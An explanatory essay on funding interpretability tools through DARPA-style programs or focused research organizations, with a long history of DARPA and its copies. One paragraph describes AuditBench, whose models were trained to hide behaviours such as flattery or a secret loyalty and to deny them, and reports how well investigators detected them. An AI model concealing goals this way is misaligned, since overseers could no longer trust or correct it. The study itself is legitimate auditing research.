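# ARPA-style programs and focused research organizations as templates for interpretability research

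## Why might interpretability need a different kind of research organization?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, mainly by examining its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing an output. A language model, the kind of program behind Claude or ChatGPT, contains billions of values set by an automatic training process, so no programmer writes the rule that makes it choose one word over another. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), contrasts this with a video game, in which a character speaks a line because a person programmed it to. Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and concedes that its staff do not know precisely why their models make the choices they do.

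*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) says that people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on unfamiliar inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling it. The review divides the work into three steps, in which researchers split the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. Even the first step is hard, because the obvious parts, single neurons, tend to respond to several unrelated things. So researchers look for patterns spread across many neurons, and they call a pattern a feature when it appears to stand for something a person can name.

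### Reading activations and changing them

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) includes a small example. Researchers gave Claude the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and Claude completed it with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Does the model still represent something like "spider" before it answers?

To find out, the researchers built a tool for reading the model's activations, called the Jacobian lens. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the activation pattern that, on average over a thousand varied prompts, makes the model more likely to output that word later. When the researchers applied the lens to the activations partway through the spider question, it showed "spider".

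That is only a correlation. The pattern might be a by-product of a computation happening elsewhere, much as a scoreboard tracks a game without affecting it (the comparison is Anthropic's). To test this, the researchers measured how much of the "spider" pattern and how much of the "ant" pattern was present in the activations, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper behind the example, gives the edit as h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where h is the original activation, V holds the two patterns, c is the pair of amounts and σ swaps them.

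One changed answer could be a fluke, so a better test applied the same swap of "France" for "China" to four questions about France. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan, which is hard to explain unless all four computations use the same pattern.

The method finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and the published examples are successes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies a different technique to an earlier Claude model and estimates that the technique gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

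Anthropic's researchers could do all this because they have access to Claude's internals. Outsiders don't, so they have to start from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anybody can download. They then need a list of features to look for, software that can access the model's internals, and some way to check that the method gives right answers.

### Dictionaries, testbeds and tooling

An open dictionary is a published set of features for one model. Most come from a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that represents each activation as a mix of a few features from a very long list. A researcher can download the dictionary, run text through the model, see which features are active, and then strengthen or weaken one of them. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a Qwen model that received a prompt in English and switched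 to Chinese halfway through its reply. The team ranked the features by strength, found a highly active one associated with Chinese, and suppressed it, which removed the unwanted Chinese. The edit is h′ = h + αd, where h is the original activation, d is the feature's direction, and a negative α weakens the feature. Each dictionary in the release fits one layer of one model, so a new model needs a new set, and the sets are large. For *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers open models of up to 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

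A testbed is a collection of models or tasks whose right answers are known because its builders planted them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors each, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it. A researcher gives an automated investigator a tool, lets it question the models, and counts how often it names the planted behavior. With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised that to 58.0% without using the models' activations, by having a second model write many openings for the target to continue. Sparse autoencoders added little, which the people who build them would have trouble learning without a testbed. *Pando* (2026) applies the same idea to a hidden decision rule that its makers know exactly.

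Tooling is the software and hosted services people use to read, change and display activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes two tools for working on the internals of large open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a website that the engineer Johnny Lin started in 2023, lets a researcher look up a feature, see the passages that activate it, and try steering a model with it. When Lin published the code (*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, 2025), the site's data covered 11 models and more than 60 million features and similar items. Dictionaries also depend on tooling. The download page for one of Google's *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries directs users to SAELens, an open-source library that loads it in a few lines of code.

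### Who pays for something everyone can use?

Economists call things of this sort public goods. A public good is non-rivalrous (my use leaves as much for you) and non-excludable (nobody can be kept from using it). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry illustrates the first property with music, which one listener can enjoy without diminishing another's enjoyment, and the second with a streetlight, which shines for the neighbors whether or not they helped pay for it.

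A dictionary on a public website and open-source code both meet the two parts of the definition of a public good. But before publication the owner can keep the files private or charge for them, so a dictionary becomes a public good only if the owner gives it away. Hosted services fit the definition less well, because two researchers cannot use the same processor at the same moment and each extra user makes the service more expensive to run.

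A public good benefits many people, but its builder bears the cost. Suppose a tool costs $1 million to make and would save each of 100 laboratories $50,000. It is worth $5 million to the field, but no single laboratory would save enough to justify paying for it alone. The laboratories could share the cost, but each does better by waiting for the others to pay. The builder therefore needs some other reward, which in research is usually an academic career or a company's profits.

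An academic researcher who builds a useful tool can write a paper about it, and the paper counts toward the next job. When the models change and the tool stops working with them, repairing it takes weeks and seldom yields another paper. *A survey of the state of the practice for research software*, which covers the United States, describes the creation and upkeep of such software as ad hoc and improvised, and points to a lack of clear career incentives. Grants don't solve this problem. Yehudi, Antonioletti and colleagues (2021) found that applicants avoid mentioning maintenance in proposals for fear that it will sound unoriginal, so funders never see the need and long-term planning suffers. *Software in Research* stresses that software needs continual updating, and lists students and postdocs along with faculty and staff among the people who write it in academia. Students graduate, and often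 nobody who remains knows the code as well.

That evidence concerns research software in general, but Neuronpedia is an example from interpretability itself, though Lin, its developer, is a former Apple engineer and not an academic. In *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, an appeal on the charitable funding site Manifund, Lin reported that all earlier grants, including one for $2,500, had run out by February 9, 2024, and that Lin was now paying for the site personally. Lin was working more than 70 hours a week, doing all of the coding, design, operations and fundraising, and estimated that a year would cost $250,000, near the minimum needed to keep the site running. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, later stepped in, but the case shows how fragile the site's funding was. By the end of 2025, less than two years after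 Lin's appeal, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind were relying on Neuronpedia to show their own interpretability tools to the public.

Scale is also a problem. Marblestone and Gamick argue in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025) that academic institutions generally don't provide the engineering teamwork that platforms and datasets require. They have a stake in that conclusion because they founded a nonprofit that launches focused research organizations as an alternative. Some academic work is an exception, including NNsight and NDIF, which the US National Science Foundation supports.

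Start-ups can hire and keep engineers, but they have trouble justifying free releases. Investors expect revenue, and a free dictionary brings in none directly while helping competitors as much as customers. It is safer for a start-up to keep its best tools in-house, or to build only what a client will pay for. Marblestone and Gamick make this point about venture capital and industry generally. Amodei states the motive openly for Anthropic, a much larger company. He says it will try to use interpretability commercially to create a "unique advantage", and that competitors who dislike the prospect should invest more themselves. This pressure doesn't always prevent release, since the dictionaries that Sheshadri and colleagues tested came from Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

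### The large companies give some of it away

Some shared tools are not scarce, although the argument so far predicts that they would be. Google DeepMind released free dictionaries for every size of its Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for that release, presents it as a response to a surge of research using such dictionaries. Alibaba's team also released free dictionaries for seven Qwen models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for tracing the steps a model takes toward an answer. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship program built the software with an outside group, Decode Research. Anthropic also published code for the lens in the spider example. These companies need interpretability for their own purposes, and once they have paid for a tool, releasing it costs comparatively little.

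Their releases follow their own priorities. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the main open dictionaries and finds uneven coverage. *Qwen-Scope*, for example, deals mostly with base models, the raw versions that exist before a company trains them to follow instructions, and it reads activations at only one kind of location in each layer. About a month after Alibaba released it, the ordinary research team behind the comparison filled this gap by training dictionaries for instruction-following Qwen3 models, at three kinds of location, using a public dataset. Anyone who proposes a new organization for a tool therefore has to show that researchers want that tool and that nobody already in the field will build it or keep it working.

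### Two other ways to organize the work

Where such a gap exists, a funder could borrow from two established forms. The first is the ARPA-style program, named after the US defense research agency now called DARPA. One program manager, a technical specialist in a temporary post, designs an effort around a stated goal and pays outside universities, companies and laboratories to pursue it. According to Marblestone and Gamick, DARPA writes specific, quantitative goals into these groups' contracts.

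A focused research organization, or FRO, is a nonprofit start-up that exists for a fixed period to build one public tool, dataset or method. Marblestone and Gamick looked for projects that would need 10 to 30 full-time employees, $20–50 million and three to seven years.

ARPA-style programs and focused research organizations (FROs) differ mainly in who employs the researchers. A program coordinates many outside teams, while an FRO hires one team of its own. Graduate students in a program still need papers and companies still need revenue, so the program manager has to fund publication and upkeep explicitly or risk not getting them. An FRO's employees can work solely on a tool, but only until the organization closes, and someone else must agree before then to maintain it.

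## How does a DARPA program work?

The US government founded the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in 1958, after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, to prevent similar technological surprises. The agency spends more than $3 billion a year and has no laboratories of its own. According to an archived DARPA page, it has about 100 program managers and roughly 250 active programs, which last three to five years on average. In slides for prospective applicants, DARPA (2025) defines a project as a temporary effort with a specific objective, and a program as a group of related projects that serve a larger goal.

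One program, Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), ran from 2004 to early 2008 and aimed to get small driverless vehicles across rough country. It is a good example because all the teams programmed the same robot and DARPA scored every team the same way.

### The manager

Larry Jackel, who conceived LAGR, knew the machine learning groups at Bell Laboratories but had no direct experience in robotics. As Jackel (2019) recalls in *Program Management at DARPA*, the agency first gave him two programs that were about to end, one on autonomous navigation and one on vehicle mobility. He spent six months watching field tests and asking questions. Then he worked out what was limiting the robots and proposed three new programs.

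Jinendra Ranka, a DARPA manager from 2008 to 2013, arrived with ideas and, according to Ranka's *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation*, had a desk and the freedom to work on them three weeks after an interview with the agency's director. Joshua Elliott, who worked there from 2017 to 2023, says in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that the biggest part of the job interview is a practice pitch for a program, but that nine times out of ten the new manager ends up running a modified version of it or something else entirely. The job offer doesn't commit DARPA to the program either. Ranka says approval can take from a few weeks to years.

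A manager's first contract lasts two years, and most stay for three to five. Their ID badges show the date they have to leave. The short term creates urgency and brings in new ideas, since about a fifth of the managers leave every year. It also lets DARPA hire people who would never take a permanent government job. Recruiting is still hard. *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* (Windham, 2019) explains that professors can usually take leave from their universities, but company employees normally have to resign, and the pay is much lower than in industry.

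When a program manager leaves, their programs can lose continuity because a successor inherits them and decides whether and how to continue them. LAGR changed managers in mid-2007, less than a year before it ended.

### Where the ideas come from

Managers need a vision of what might be possible, but many of the technical ideas come from the researchers they fund. This is the central claim of *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs's study of one DARPA office between 1992 and 2008, which draws on about fifty interviews with managers, professors and people in industry. In a later summary, *ARPA*, Fuchs (2019) calls the manager "the central node to which ideas flow".

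Her best example concerns silicon-germanium, a material for computer chips. In the 1990s Jason Woo of the University of California, Los Angeles showed a DARPA manager a two-point graph of how the material's bandgap (the energy an electron needs before it can carry current) changed with the share of germanium. The manager replied that two dots don't make a program and asked for a third. Woo faxed it over the next day and got a small grant. The manager also phoned Bernard Meyerson at IBM, found that IBM had been looking at the same effect, and gave the company about $2 million. A third researcher, Eugene Fitzgerald, was working on it too.

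Fitzgerald and Meyerson had never published or patented anything together, and at first the manager may have been the only person who knew what all three were doing. As a condition of funding, DARPA then required them to present their work to one another at workshops, though they could share some company secrets only with the manager.

Managers also fund competing approaches to the same problem. For a different kind of chip, one manager paid IBM to develop a thick-film version and Lincoln Laboratory to develop a thin-film one. "I pitted Lincoln against IBM," the manager told Fuchs, and both succeeded.

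Fuchs shows how managers influence research more convincingly than she shows that their influence helped. Two of the four technologies she studied had already reached commercial chips by then, and much of her account comes from people who gave or received the funding. Workshops that spread knowledge can also make participants converge too early. One professor complained to her that the companies at a DARPA workshop were all telling each other their plans and all doing the same thing.

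### Cheap tests before the pitch

Before asking for a full program, a manager often pays for a "seedling", a small, quick study of the riskiest assumption. Ranka says a seedling should move an idea from disbelief to doubt. The study needn't prove that the program will work. The manager also prepares a straw-man solution, which is one approach described in enough detail to estimate the cost and schedule. Teams that apply can propose a different approach.

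DARPA has tried to make this stage fast. In a 2025 call, its Defense Sciences Office describes small exploratory investments that can start within 120 days of someone having the idea. Its Strategic Technology Office prioritizes short studies and experiments, and says an ideal study helps a manager answer some of the "Heilmeier questions".

George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, wrote these questions to test proposed programs. The left column below paraphrases the version that Ranka reproduces, and the right column gives the kind of proposal each question should catch.

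| Question | What it screens out |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, without any jargon? | A topic with no goal, or a goal that only specialists can follow |
| How do people do it now, and what are the limits? | Work that repeats an existing solution or overlooks an easy one |
| What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed? | An old idea with a known flaw, or a hope without evidence |
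| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | A clever result that nobody would use |
| What are the risks? | A plan that seems safe because nobody has looked for its weak points |
| How much will it cost? | A small gain at a very large price |
| How long will it take? | Open-ended research, or an aim too distant for one program |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | Work that nobody could ever judge a failure |

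LAGR had good answers to most of these. According to Scientific American's *No Directions Required*, existing robots could see only about 25 feet ahead, so they often drove into dead ends. LAGR's new approach was to use machine learning, and its exams were regular test drives against the best existing software.

Good answers to the questions don't make a program likely to succeed, and Ranka admits to knowing no way to predict which programs will. But the questions can expose a program that nobody has thought through. This fits Ranka's account of how DARPA judges failure. A manager fails by misunderstanding the problem or setting poor targets, not by picking a problem that turns out to be too hard.

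### Two people to convince

A manager needs approval from the director of one of DARPA's offices and then from the agency's director. Jackel's office directors coached him and helped him prepare his briefings, and Tony Tether, who then ran the agency, made the final decision.

A panel of experts called the tech council also questions the manager, but it can only advise. Benjamin Reinhardt, who studies how research organizations work, argues that this avoids decision by committee and leaves the director and the manager fully responsible (quoted by the economist Arnold Kling). Committees tend to reject strange ideas because such ideas usually have at least one convincing critic. They also take time, which is a problem for a manager with a four-year term.

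DARPA supervises programs lightly after approving them. It has no separate audit office, and Jackel reported to senior management on each program about once a year. The system therefore relies heavily on the judgment of very few people, and a new director can change a great deal. Fuchs found that under Tether, who became director in 2001, the share of DARPA's money going to university researchers fell by nearly half.

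### The public call and the contracts

Once the director agrees, the manager publishes a call for proposals, called a Broad Agency Announcement, that sets out the goal, the targets and the rules. According to Ranka, writing the call and getting it cleared typically takes a month, applicants have 45 to 60 days, choosing the winners takes two months, and signing contracts takes three more. Ranka puts the total at about six months, but the steps add up to nearly eight if they run one after another. I-Connect007's *Disruptioneering* reports that in one DARPA office the wait between proposal and contract was often six months or longer. A manager with a four-year term could easily spend a sixth of it waiting for the work to start.

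DARPA used to fund projects more quickly. The Good Science Project traces part of the slowdown to a 1984 law on competition in government contracts. The law required agencies to advertise any purchase above $10,000 and then wait thirty days, which made it harder for managers to fund a promising idea immediately.

Competition also wastes applicants' time. Jackel had perhaps a hundred proposals to read, and DARPA typically received five to ten times as many as it could fund. Ranka estimates that a good proposal takes several people about a month. If each of Jackel's took three people a month, applicants spent about 25 person-years on them, most of it on proposals that were rejected. In many calls, managers now ask for a short abstract first so that they can discourage weaker applicants from writing a full proposal.

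The manager leads a small group of government employees who rank the proposals, and the director funds the list from the top until the money runs out. The National Science Foundation asks outside professors to judge applications. DARPA's method is faster and makes it easier to choose proposals that fit together. Elliott divided one program, on software that could help human teams cooperate, into three technical areas: the software, the psychology of teams, and a shared test environment. Elliott then looked for the best proposals in each area, with a single team to build the test environment and evaluate the other teams.

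### A risky program made of safer projects

In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why and how does DARPA work?* (2020), Reinhardt describes DARPA programs as "high-risk aggregations of lower-risk projects."

Suppose a new system needs five components, and five teams each have an 80% chance of delivering one. If those chances are independent, all five teams will succeed with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Each team can expect to finish its job even though the program as a whole will probably fail. The manager, who chose which components to combine, carries that extra risk. This makes it easier to recruit teams, because a company or a professor may gladly take on a hard component but not a project that will probably fail.

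Funding several rival teams makes it more likely that at least one will solve the problem. If six teams each have a 20% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. The probability is lower if all six share a mistaken assumption, so their approaches should differ. One manager told Fuchs that six teams were necessary because nobody could tell which technology would win, and a director who funded only four might exclude the one that would have succeeded.

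Reinhardt's figures are consistent with this picture. DARPA ends only about 10% of projects early, yet no more than 5 to 10 programs in 100 produce transformative research. A less flattering explanation for the low cancellation rate is that managers don't like cancelling projects.

LAGR confined most of its risk to the software. DARPA hired Carnegie Mellon University's robotics engineers to build the vehicles, which was demanding but familiar work. They delivered 12 robots in seven months, in time for the program's first meeting, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Learning Robots*. Eight teams then competed on the software, using identical robots about the size of a supermarket cart. Teams could replace one module of the existing software at a time, so they could try a better way of spotting obstacles without writing a whole navigation system.

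### Phases, targets and LAGR's monthly tests

DARPA usually divides a program into phases. At a go/no-go point between phases, it decides from the evidence so far whether a team continues. How strictly it does this depends on the director. Fuchs found that researchers had considerable discretion in the 1990s, whereas Tether, as director, tied their money to results typically due within six to nine months. One program under Tether, on optical communication inside computer chips, gave teams nine months to build working devices. In the next phase, they had two years to design networks connecting the devices, with a measurable milestone every six months.

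LAGR had two phases of 18 months. Scientific American reported that the eight teams received $2 million to $3 million each. That comes to $16–24 million, not counting the robots and the tests. After three months of practice, the teams began sending DARPA new code about once a month. Government testers loaded it onto their own copies of the robot and ran it on courses of about 100 meters that the teams hadn't seen. NIST's *DARPA Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR) Project (Concluded)* counts 27 tests in all.

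Raw speeds would have been hard to compare, because one month's course might be open grass and the next might be thick with trees. DARPA therefore ran the same existing software, called the baseline, on every course, and divided each team's speed by the baseline's:

score = team's average speed ÷ baseline's average speed on the same course

A score of 1.2 means the team was 20% faster than the baseline. To enter the second phase, a team had to reach 1.1 on two of the last three tests of the first phase. DARPA set this threshold low so that teams could try risky methods that might not be ready after 18 months. All eight teams passed, with scores from 1.2 to 2.2. The second-phase target was 3.

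The threshold was fixed, so teams didn't have to beat each other to continue, and any number of the eight could pass. That made it safer to share methods and even code, which DARPA encouraged. In the second phase, DARPA asked teams to give their best algorithms to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that had started as one of the eight teams. NIST stopped competing, built a framework that could run any team's algorithm, and entered the combined systems in eight later tests.

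Frequent tests had a price. Some teams found that the monthly cycle distracted them from slower work and would have preferred longer gaps.

### Steering a program

Teams and managers rarely get everything right at the start, so managers have wide powers to change a program while it is running. They can stop one team's work and move the money to another. According to Windham, some directors let managers revise milestones freely, while others require formal approval. Managers can control large budgets. Jackel says that Gill Pratt, a later robotics manager, had about $50 million a year for six years.

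Elliott once used this freedom to scrap a complicated system for extracting causes and effects from text, after spending $10 million to $12 million on it over four years in one program. When large language models arrived, Elliott replaced it with an adapted language model, which worked as well on the first attempt and sometimes much better. Elliott counts this as a technical failure because the original plan hadn't anticipated how fast the field would move. But a manager who had to follow that plan would have kept paying for the worse system.

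Ranka and Jackel used their powers differently. Ranka compares the manager to a company's chief executive, with the office director and agency director as the board. Ranka emphasizes defining the problem, choosing measurements that don't favor any particular solution, and attacking risks as they appear. Jackel behaved more like a member of the research team. He suggested ways for the robotics groups to use machine learning, helped plan the experiments, and spent much of his time testing robots in the mountains or the desert.

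Both styles need technical knowledge, but Jackel's needs more of the manager's time. Elliott's programs involved meetings of up to 200 people every six months, day-long visits to each team, and working-group calls five times a week. Elliott regrets running too many programs at once, because some things got neglected. Jackel also noticed that researchers never contradict a manager whose money they want, so a manager who gets closely involved can easily mistake politeness for agreement.

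### Handing over the result

DARPA doesn't plan to maintain the technology it funds, so its managers try to arrange a transition, in which a military service, a company or another funder takes it over. Under Tether, they often devoted a program's last phase to this. DARPA's backing can also persuade others to invest. In the silicon-germanium case, the manager told Fuchs that DARPA's grant gave IBM the validation it needed to spend its own money, and that IBM's investment was the real tipping point.

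Transition takes different skills from starting a program. Statecraft's interview with Elliott describes it as knocking on a thousand doors in a large bureaucracy, and the people who are best at inspiring new research may be bad at that. The deadline makes transition harder because when a program ends, its money goes elsewhere and its manager usually leaves. DARPA warns visitors to its archive that the people who ran old programs may no longer be available to answer questions. If the technology is promising but unfinished, a current manager who wants to continue the work can run a follow-on program.

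For LAGR's last test, in San Antonio, Texas, DARPA put the goal directly behind a dead end made of plastic barriers four feet high. A robot with good long-range vision would go around from the start. Many robots couldn't see far enough and drove in, but after two runs they had usually mapped the barrier well enough to avoid it. Yann LeCun, who led New York University's part of one team, told Scientific American that the best systems were 2.5 times as fast as the baseline, while other accounts put the gain at about threefold. The program therefore either just reached its second-phase target or fell a little short, though progress in the preceding decades had been much slower.

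Engineers immediately moved LAGR's best software for judging distance and tracking a robot's own movement into Crusher, a much larger off-road vehicle. Crusher belonged to another DARPA program, so the agency was itself the user. The standard robots also found users. NREC's *Learning Robots* mentions more than a dozen customers with 30 machines, for whom Carnegie Mellon's engineers provided spare parts, training and technical support. Nobody had made any commitment to the rest of the software. LeCun saw great potential in some of the techniques but worried that the researchers would disperse and nothing would come of them.

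## Does the record show that the DARPA model works and can be copied?

LAGR came close to its final target, but it was one of many DARPA programs, and outsiders know little about how the others turned out. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that only two academic researchers are known to have gained access to DARPA's internal archives. The case for the model therefore rests on famous successes, estimates by people who know the agency well, and a few statistical studies. Most of those studies concern ARPA-E, a copy of DARPA that the US Department of Energy has run since 2009.

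### Famous successes

DARPA helped create the internet, GPS, personal computing and stealth aircraft. In *DARPA and its ARPA-E and IARPA clones*, Bonvillian calls this record unparalleled and argues that ARPA-E and the intelligence agencies' version, IARPA, show that the model is now proven.

People pick these examples after the fact, and any large investor looks good if you list only its best investments. To judge the model, you would also need to know what DARPA spent on everything else and which successes would have happened without it. *A Case Study on DARPA* (Yerger, 2024) mentions some of the other projects, including a mechanical elephant for transport and research into the paranormal. Project AGILE, which worked on weapons for the Vietnam War, led to its manager's conviction for embezzlement, yet its secrecy helped it survive for over a decade.

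Most of the successes are also old. Yerger cites Reinhardt, who went through DARPA's own timeline of achievements and found that more than 70% of the outstanding ones came before 1972, when ARPA became DARPA. The agency therefore produced outstanding achievements at about eight times the rate in its first 14 years as in the next 48. Part of the gap may exist only because older technologies have had longer to become famous. Yerger also concedes that the Cold War, rather than the agency's structure, may explain the early results.

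The early agency didn't work the way LAGR did. J. C. R. Licklider, who started the computing research that led to the internet, had a vision of networked, interactive computers but no specific goals or roadmap. Congress approved the agency's money as a lump sum, whereas it now wants a budget and a description for each program. Heilmeier's questions also came later. The internet is therefore decent evidence for giving an exceptional person money and freedom, but weak evidence for milestones and go/no-go points. Even today, atypical programs are common at DARPA, Cheney and Van Atta write in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*. A government that wants to copy the agency has to decide which version to copy.

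### How often do programs succeed?

Reinhardt's estimate that 5 to 10 of every 100 programs are transformative is best read as an informed guess. Marginal Revolution reprints it without a count of programs to support it, and Reinhardt describes the essay it comes from, *Why Does Darpa Work?*, as "more like a collection of atomic notes than a tight essay".

Zach Lemnios, a former chief technology officer of the Pentagon, gives a much lower estimate. He says in Physics Today's *Former project manager provides inside view of innovative US defense research agency* (2016) that every decade "out pops an Internet" or something similarly important. DARPA runs about 250 programs at a time, each lasting around four years, so it starts roughly 600 in a decade. Reinhardt's rate implies that 30 to 60 of those would be transformative, compared with Lemnios's one.

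Elliott, the former DARPA manager, told Statecraft that very few programs fail completely, since even those that miss their goals often still advance a field. So the success rate is somewhere between one in 600 and nearly all, depending on what counts as success.

Someone could settle on a definition and check each program against it. The Potomac Institute tried something like this in *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), which examined how well DARPA's technology reached users. The study found that the results depended mostly on the details of each product and its circumstances, and in some cases the researchers had to choose and assign the values they were comparing.

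Young agencies are also hard to judge because rare successes take a long time to show up. Suppose a copy of DARPA completes 40 programs. If 5% of such programs are transformative, the chance that it has produced none is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If the agency has half that success rate, the chance is 36%. Congress would learn very little from an empty record, yet it has to vote on the budget every year. Azoulay and colleagues make the same argument without the arithmetic. This delay explains why researchers fall back on things they can count sooner, such as patents, papers and private investment.

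### ARPA-E's patents and its start-ups

*Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy*, by Goldstein and Narayanamurti, examines nearly 4,000 awards that the department made to outside groups from 2010 to 2015. The odds of producing both a paper and a patent were at least five times as high for ARPA-E awards as for similar awards. Five times the odds is slightly less than five times the probability. If 2% of the similar awards produced both, for example, five times the odds would mean that about 9% of ARPA-E awards did. The result is evidence against the worry that funders who push for technology get less science.

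A later study, *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020), compared the 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with 1,262 other young American clean-technology firms. After adjusting for each firm's age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital, it found that the ARPA-E firms filed patents at about twice the rate of the others (confidence interval 1.5 to 3.2 times). Firms funded by another Energy Department office had no such advantage, so government money alone probably isn't the cause. ARPA-E celebrates patents, so the difference could still come from its staff encouraging firms to file them.

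The researchers found no clear advantage in business success. ARPA-E's firms were about as likely as similar companies to survive until 2019, and about as likely to go public or be acquired. Their venture funding was between 0.7 and 5.1 times that of similar firms, so the difference could be a modest loss or a large gain. The sample of 25 companies was too small to support a firmer conclusion.

Other evaluations sound more favorable, partly because they use a different comparison. A National Academies review, announced in Lowry (2026), *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, found that companies with awards had more patents and follow-on funding than rejected applicants. Goldstein and colleagues also found that difference, but the winners in their data looked similar to ordinary clean-technology firms. The rejected applicants raised venture capital at only about a tenth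 of the rate of those firms.

It is unclear which comparison is fairer. Rejected applicants may resemble the winners in having risky, expensive plans, in which case ARPA-E's money could have rescued firms that would otherwise have struggled. But ARPA-E chose the winners because they looked more promising, and 56% of them already had venture capital, against 18% of the rejected firms. The researchers adjusted for that difference, but they couldn't adjust for everything a program director notices in a proposal. Only a lottery among good applicants would separate the effect of ARPA-E's support from its skill at choosing firms.

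For the same reason, the totals in news coverage are weak evidence that the model works. E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* reports that funded companies later raised $15.2 billion from private investors, but some of them would have raised money anyway.

### Do managers choose well?

ARPA-E's program directors use their freedom to depart from the scores outside experts give proposals. According to Azoulay and colleagues, about half of the projects funded from 2009 to 2015 would have missed the cutoff if selection had depended on scores alone. It is harder to establish whether the directors' judgment is better than the experts'.

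In *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation* (2025), Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy looked for favoritism at DARPA. They used freedom-of-information requests to get records of its payments from 2012 to 2019, which gave them 8,139 observations, and looked up the careers of DARPA's managers. They called a company or university "connected" if the manager funding it had worked or studied there. For example, the software company Kitware became connected in 2018, when it received money from a manager who had worked there for ten years.

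Connected organizations received 28% more money a year on average. They also went on to produce more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for past patents, past citations and past DARPA funding. There was no such difference in projects already under way when the connection arose, so these organizations weren't simply better at everything. The advantage was clearest among private companies, whose abilities are hardest for an outsider to judge. Among the 20 largest recipients, which collect about half of DARPA's money, connections brought no better innovation than average.

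This fits the idea that managers know things about their former colleagues that a review panel wouldn't. But the connected organizations also had more money to invent with, and the main equation doesn't adjust for the size of the current grant. Since everyone in the data had DARPA funding, the study also can't show that DARPA's managers choose better than career officials or peer reviewers would.

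There is also good evidence for nearly the opposite approach. Azoulay and colleagues cite a comparison of biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who can change direction whenever they like, with similar scientists whose government grants had predefined aims. The Hughes-funded scientists published more high-impact papers. Close management by a program manager can produce good research, but it probably works poorly where nobody yet knows what to aim for.

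### How close are the copies?

Congress created ARPA-H, which covers health, in 2022, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened in 2023. Both are too young for studies like those of ARPA-E, but their designs can be compared.

| Agency | Independence | Budget | Managers' freedom | Ready customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Separate from the military services | More than $3 billion a year | Choose teams without outside peer review | The military |
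| IARPA | Part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Smaller than DARPA's | Similar to DARPA's | Intelligence agencies |
| ARPA-E | Director reports to the energy secretary | $460 million in 2025 | Choose teams, with peer reviews as advice | None |
| ARPA-H | Within the National Institutes of Health, but director reports to the health secretary | $1.5 billion in 2025 | Design programs and choose teams | No single one |
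| ARIA | Separate public body with wide freedom from ministers | £800 million for its first years | Design programs and choose teams | None |

Agencies modeled on DARPA have kept its central idea of a temporary manager with money and discretion, but they find its political protection harder to copy. ARPA-E asks for peer reviews partly because clean energy is an easier political target than defense. In the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), the administration asked Congress to cut ARPA-E's budget from $460 million to $200 million. A manager who doubts next year's funding has good reason to avoid a risky four-year program.

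A copy can also drift from the original model without anyone deciding to change it. Yerger notes that support staff outnumber program managers at ARPA-E, which brings more process. The National Academies committee found that hiring has shifted toward people late in their careers and people from national laboratories, and that a large majority of program directors have never worked at a start-up. It recommended that ARPA-E deliberately recruit from a wider range of backgrounds and reward risk-taking.

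### Does the model need a buyer like the military?

The Defense Department can fund a prototype, then fund a demonstration, and then buy the first products. Bonvillian calls this an "extended pipeline". Elliott considers a built-in customer with a large budget the most obvious advantage of DARPA's position. The economist David Mowery went further, telling Congress in 2006 that having the military as a single customer was essential to DARPA's success. If he is right, an ARPA is unlikely to succeed in most other fields.

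Azoulay and colleagues disagree, and think the military's clear mission matters more than its purchases. They point out that the military is now a very small part of the market for many technologies it needs, including microprocessors, and that DARPA has had to find other ways to influence those technologies. The silicon-germanium case from the 1990s supports them, since the manager thought IBM's investment was decisive.

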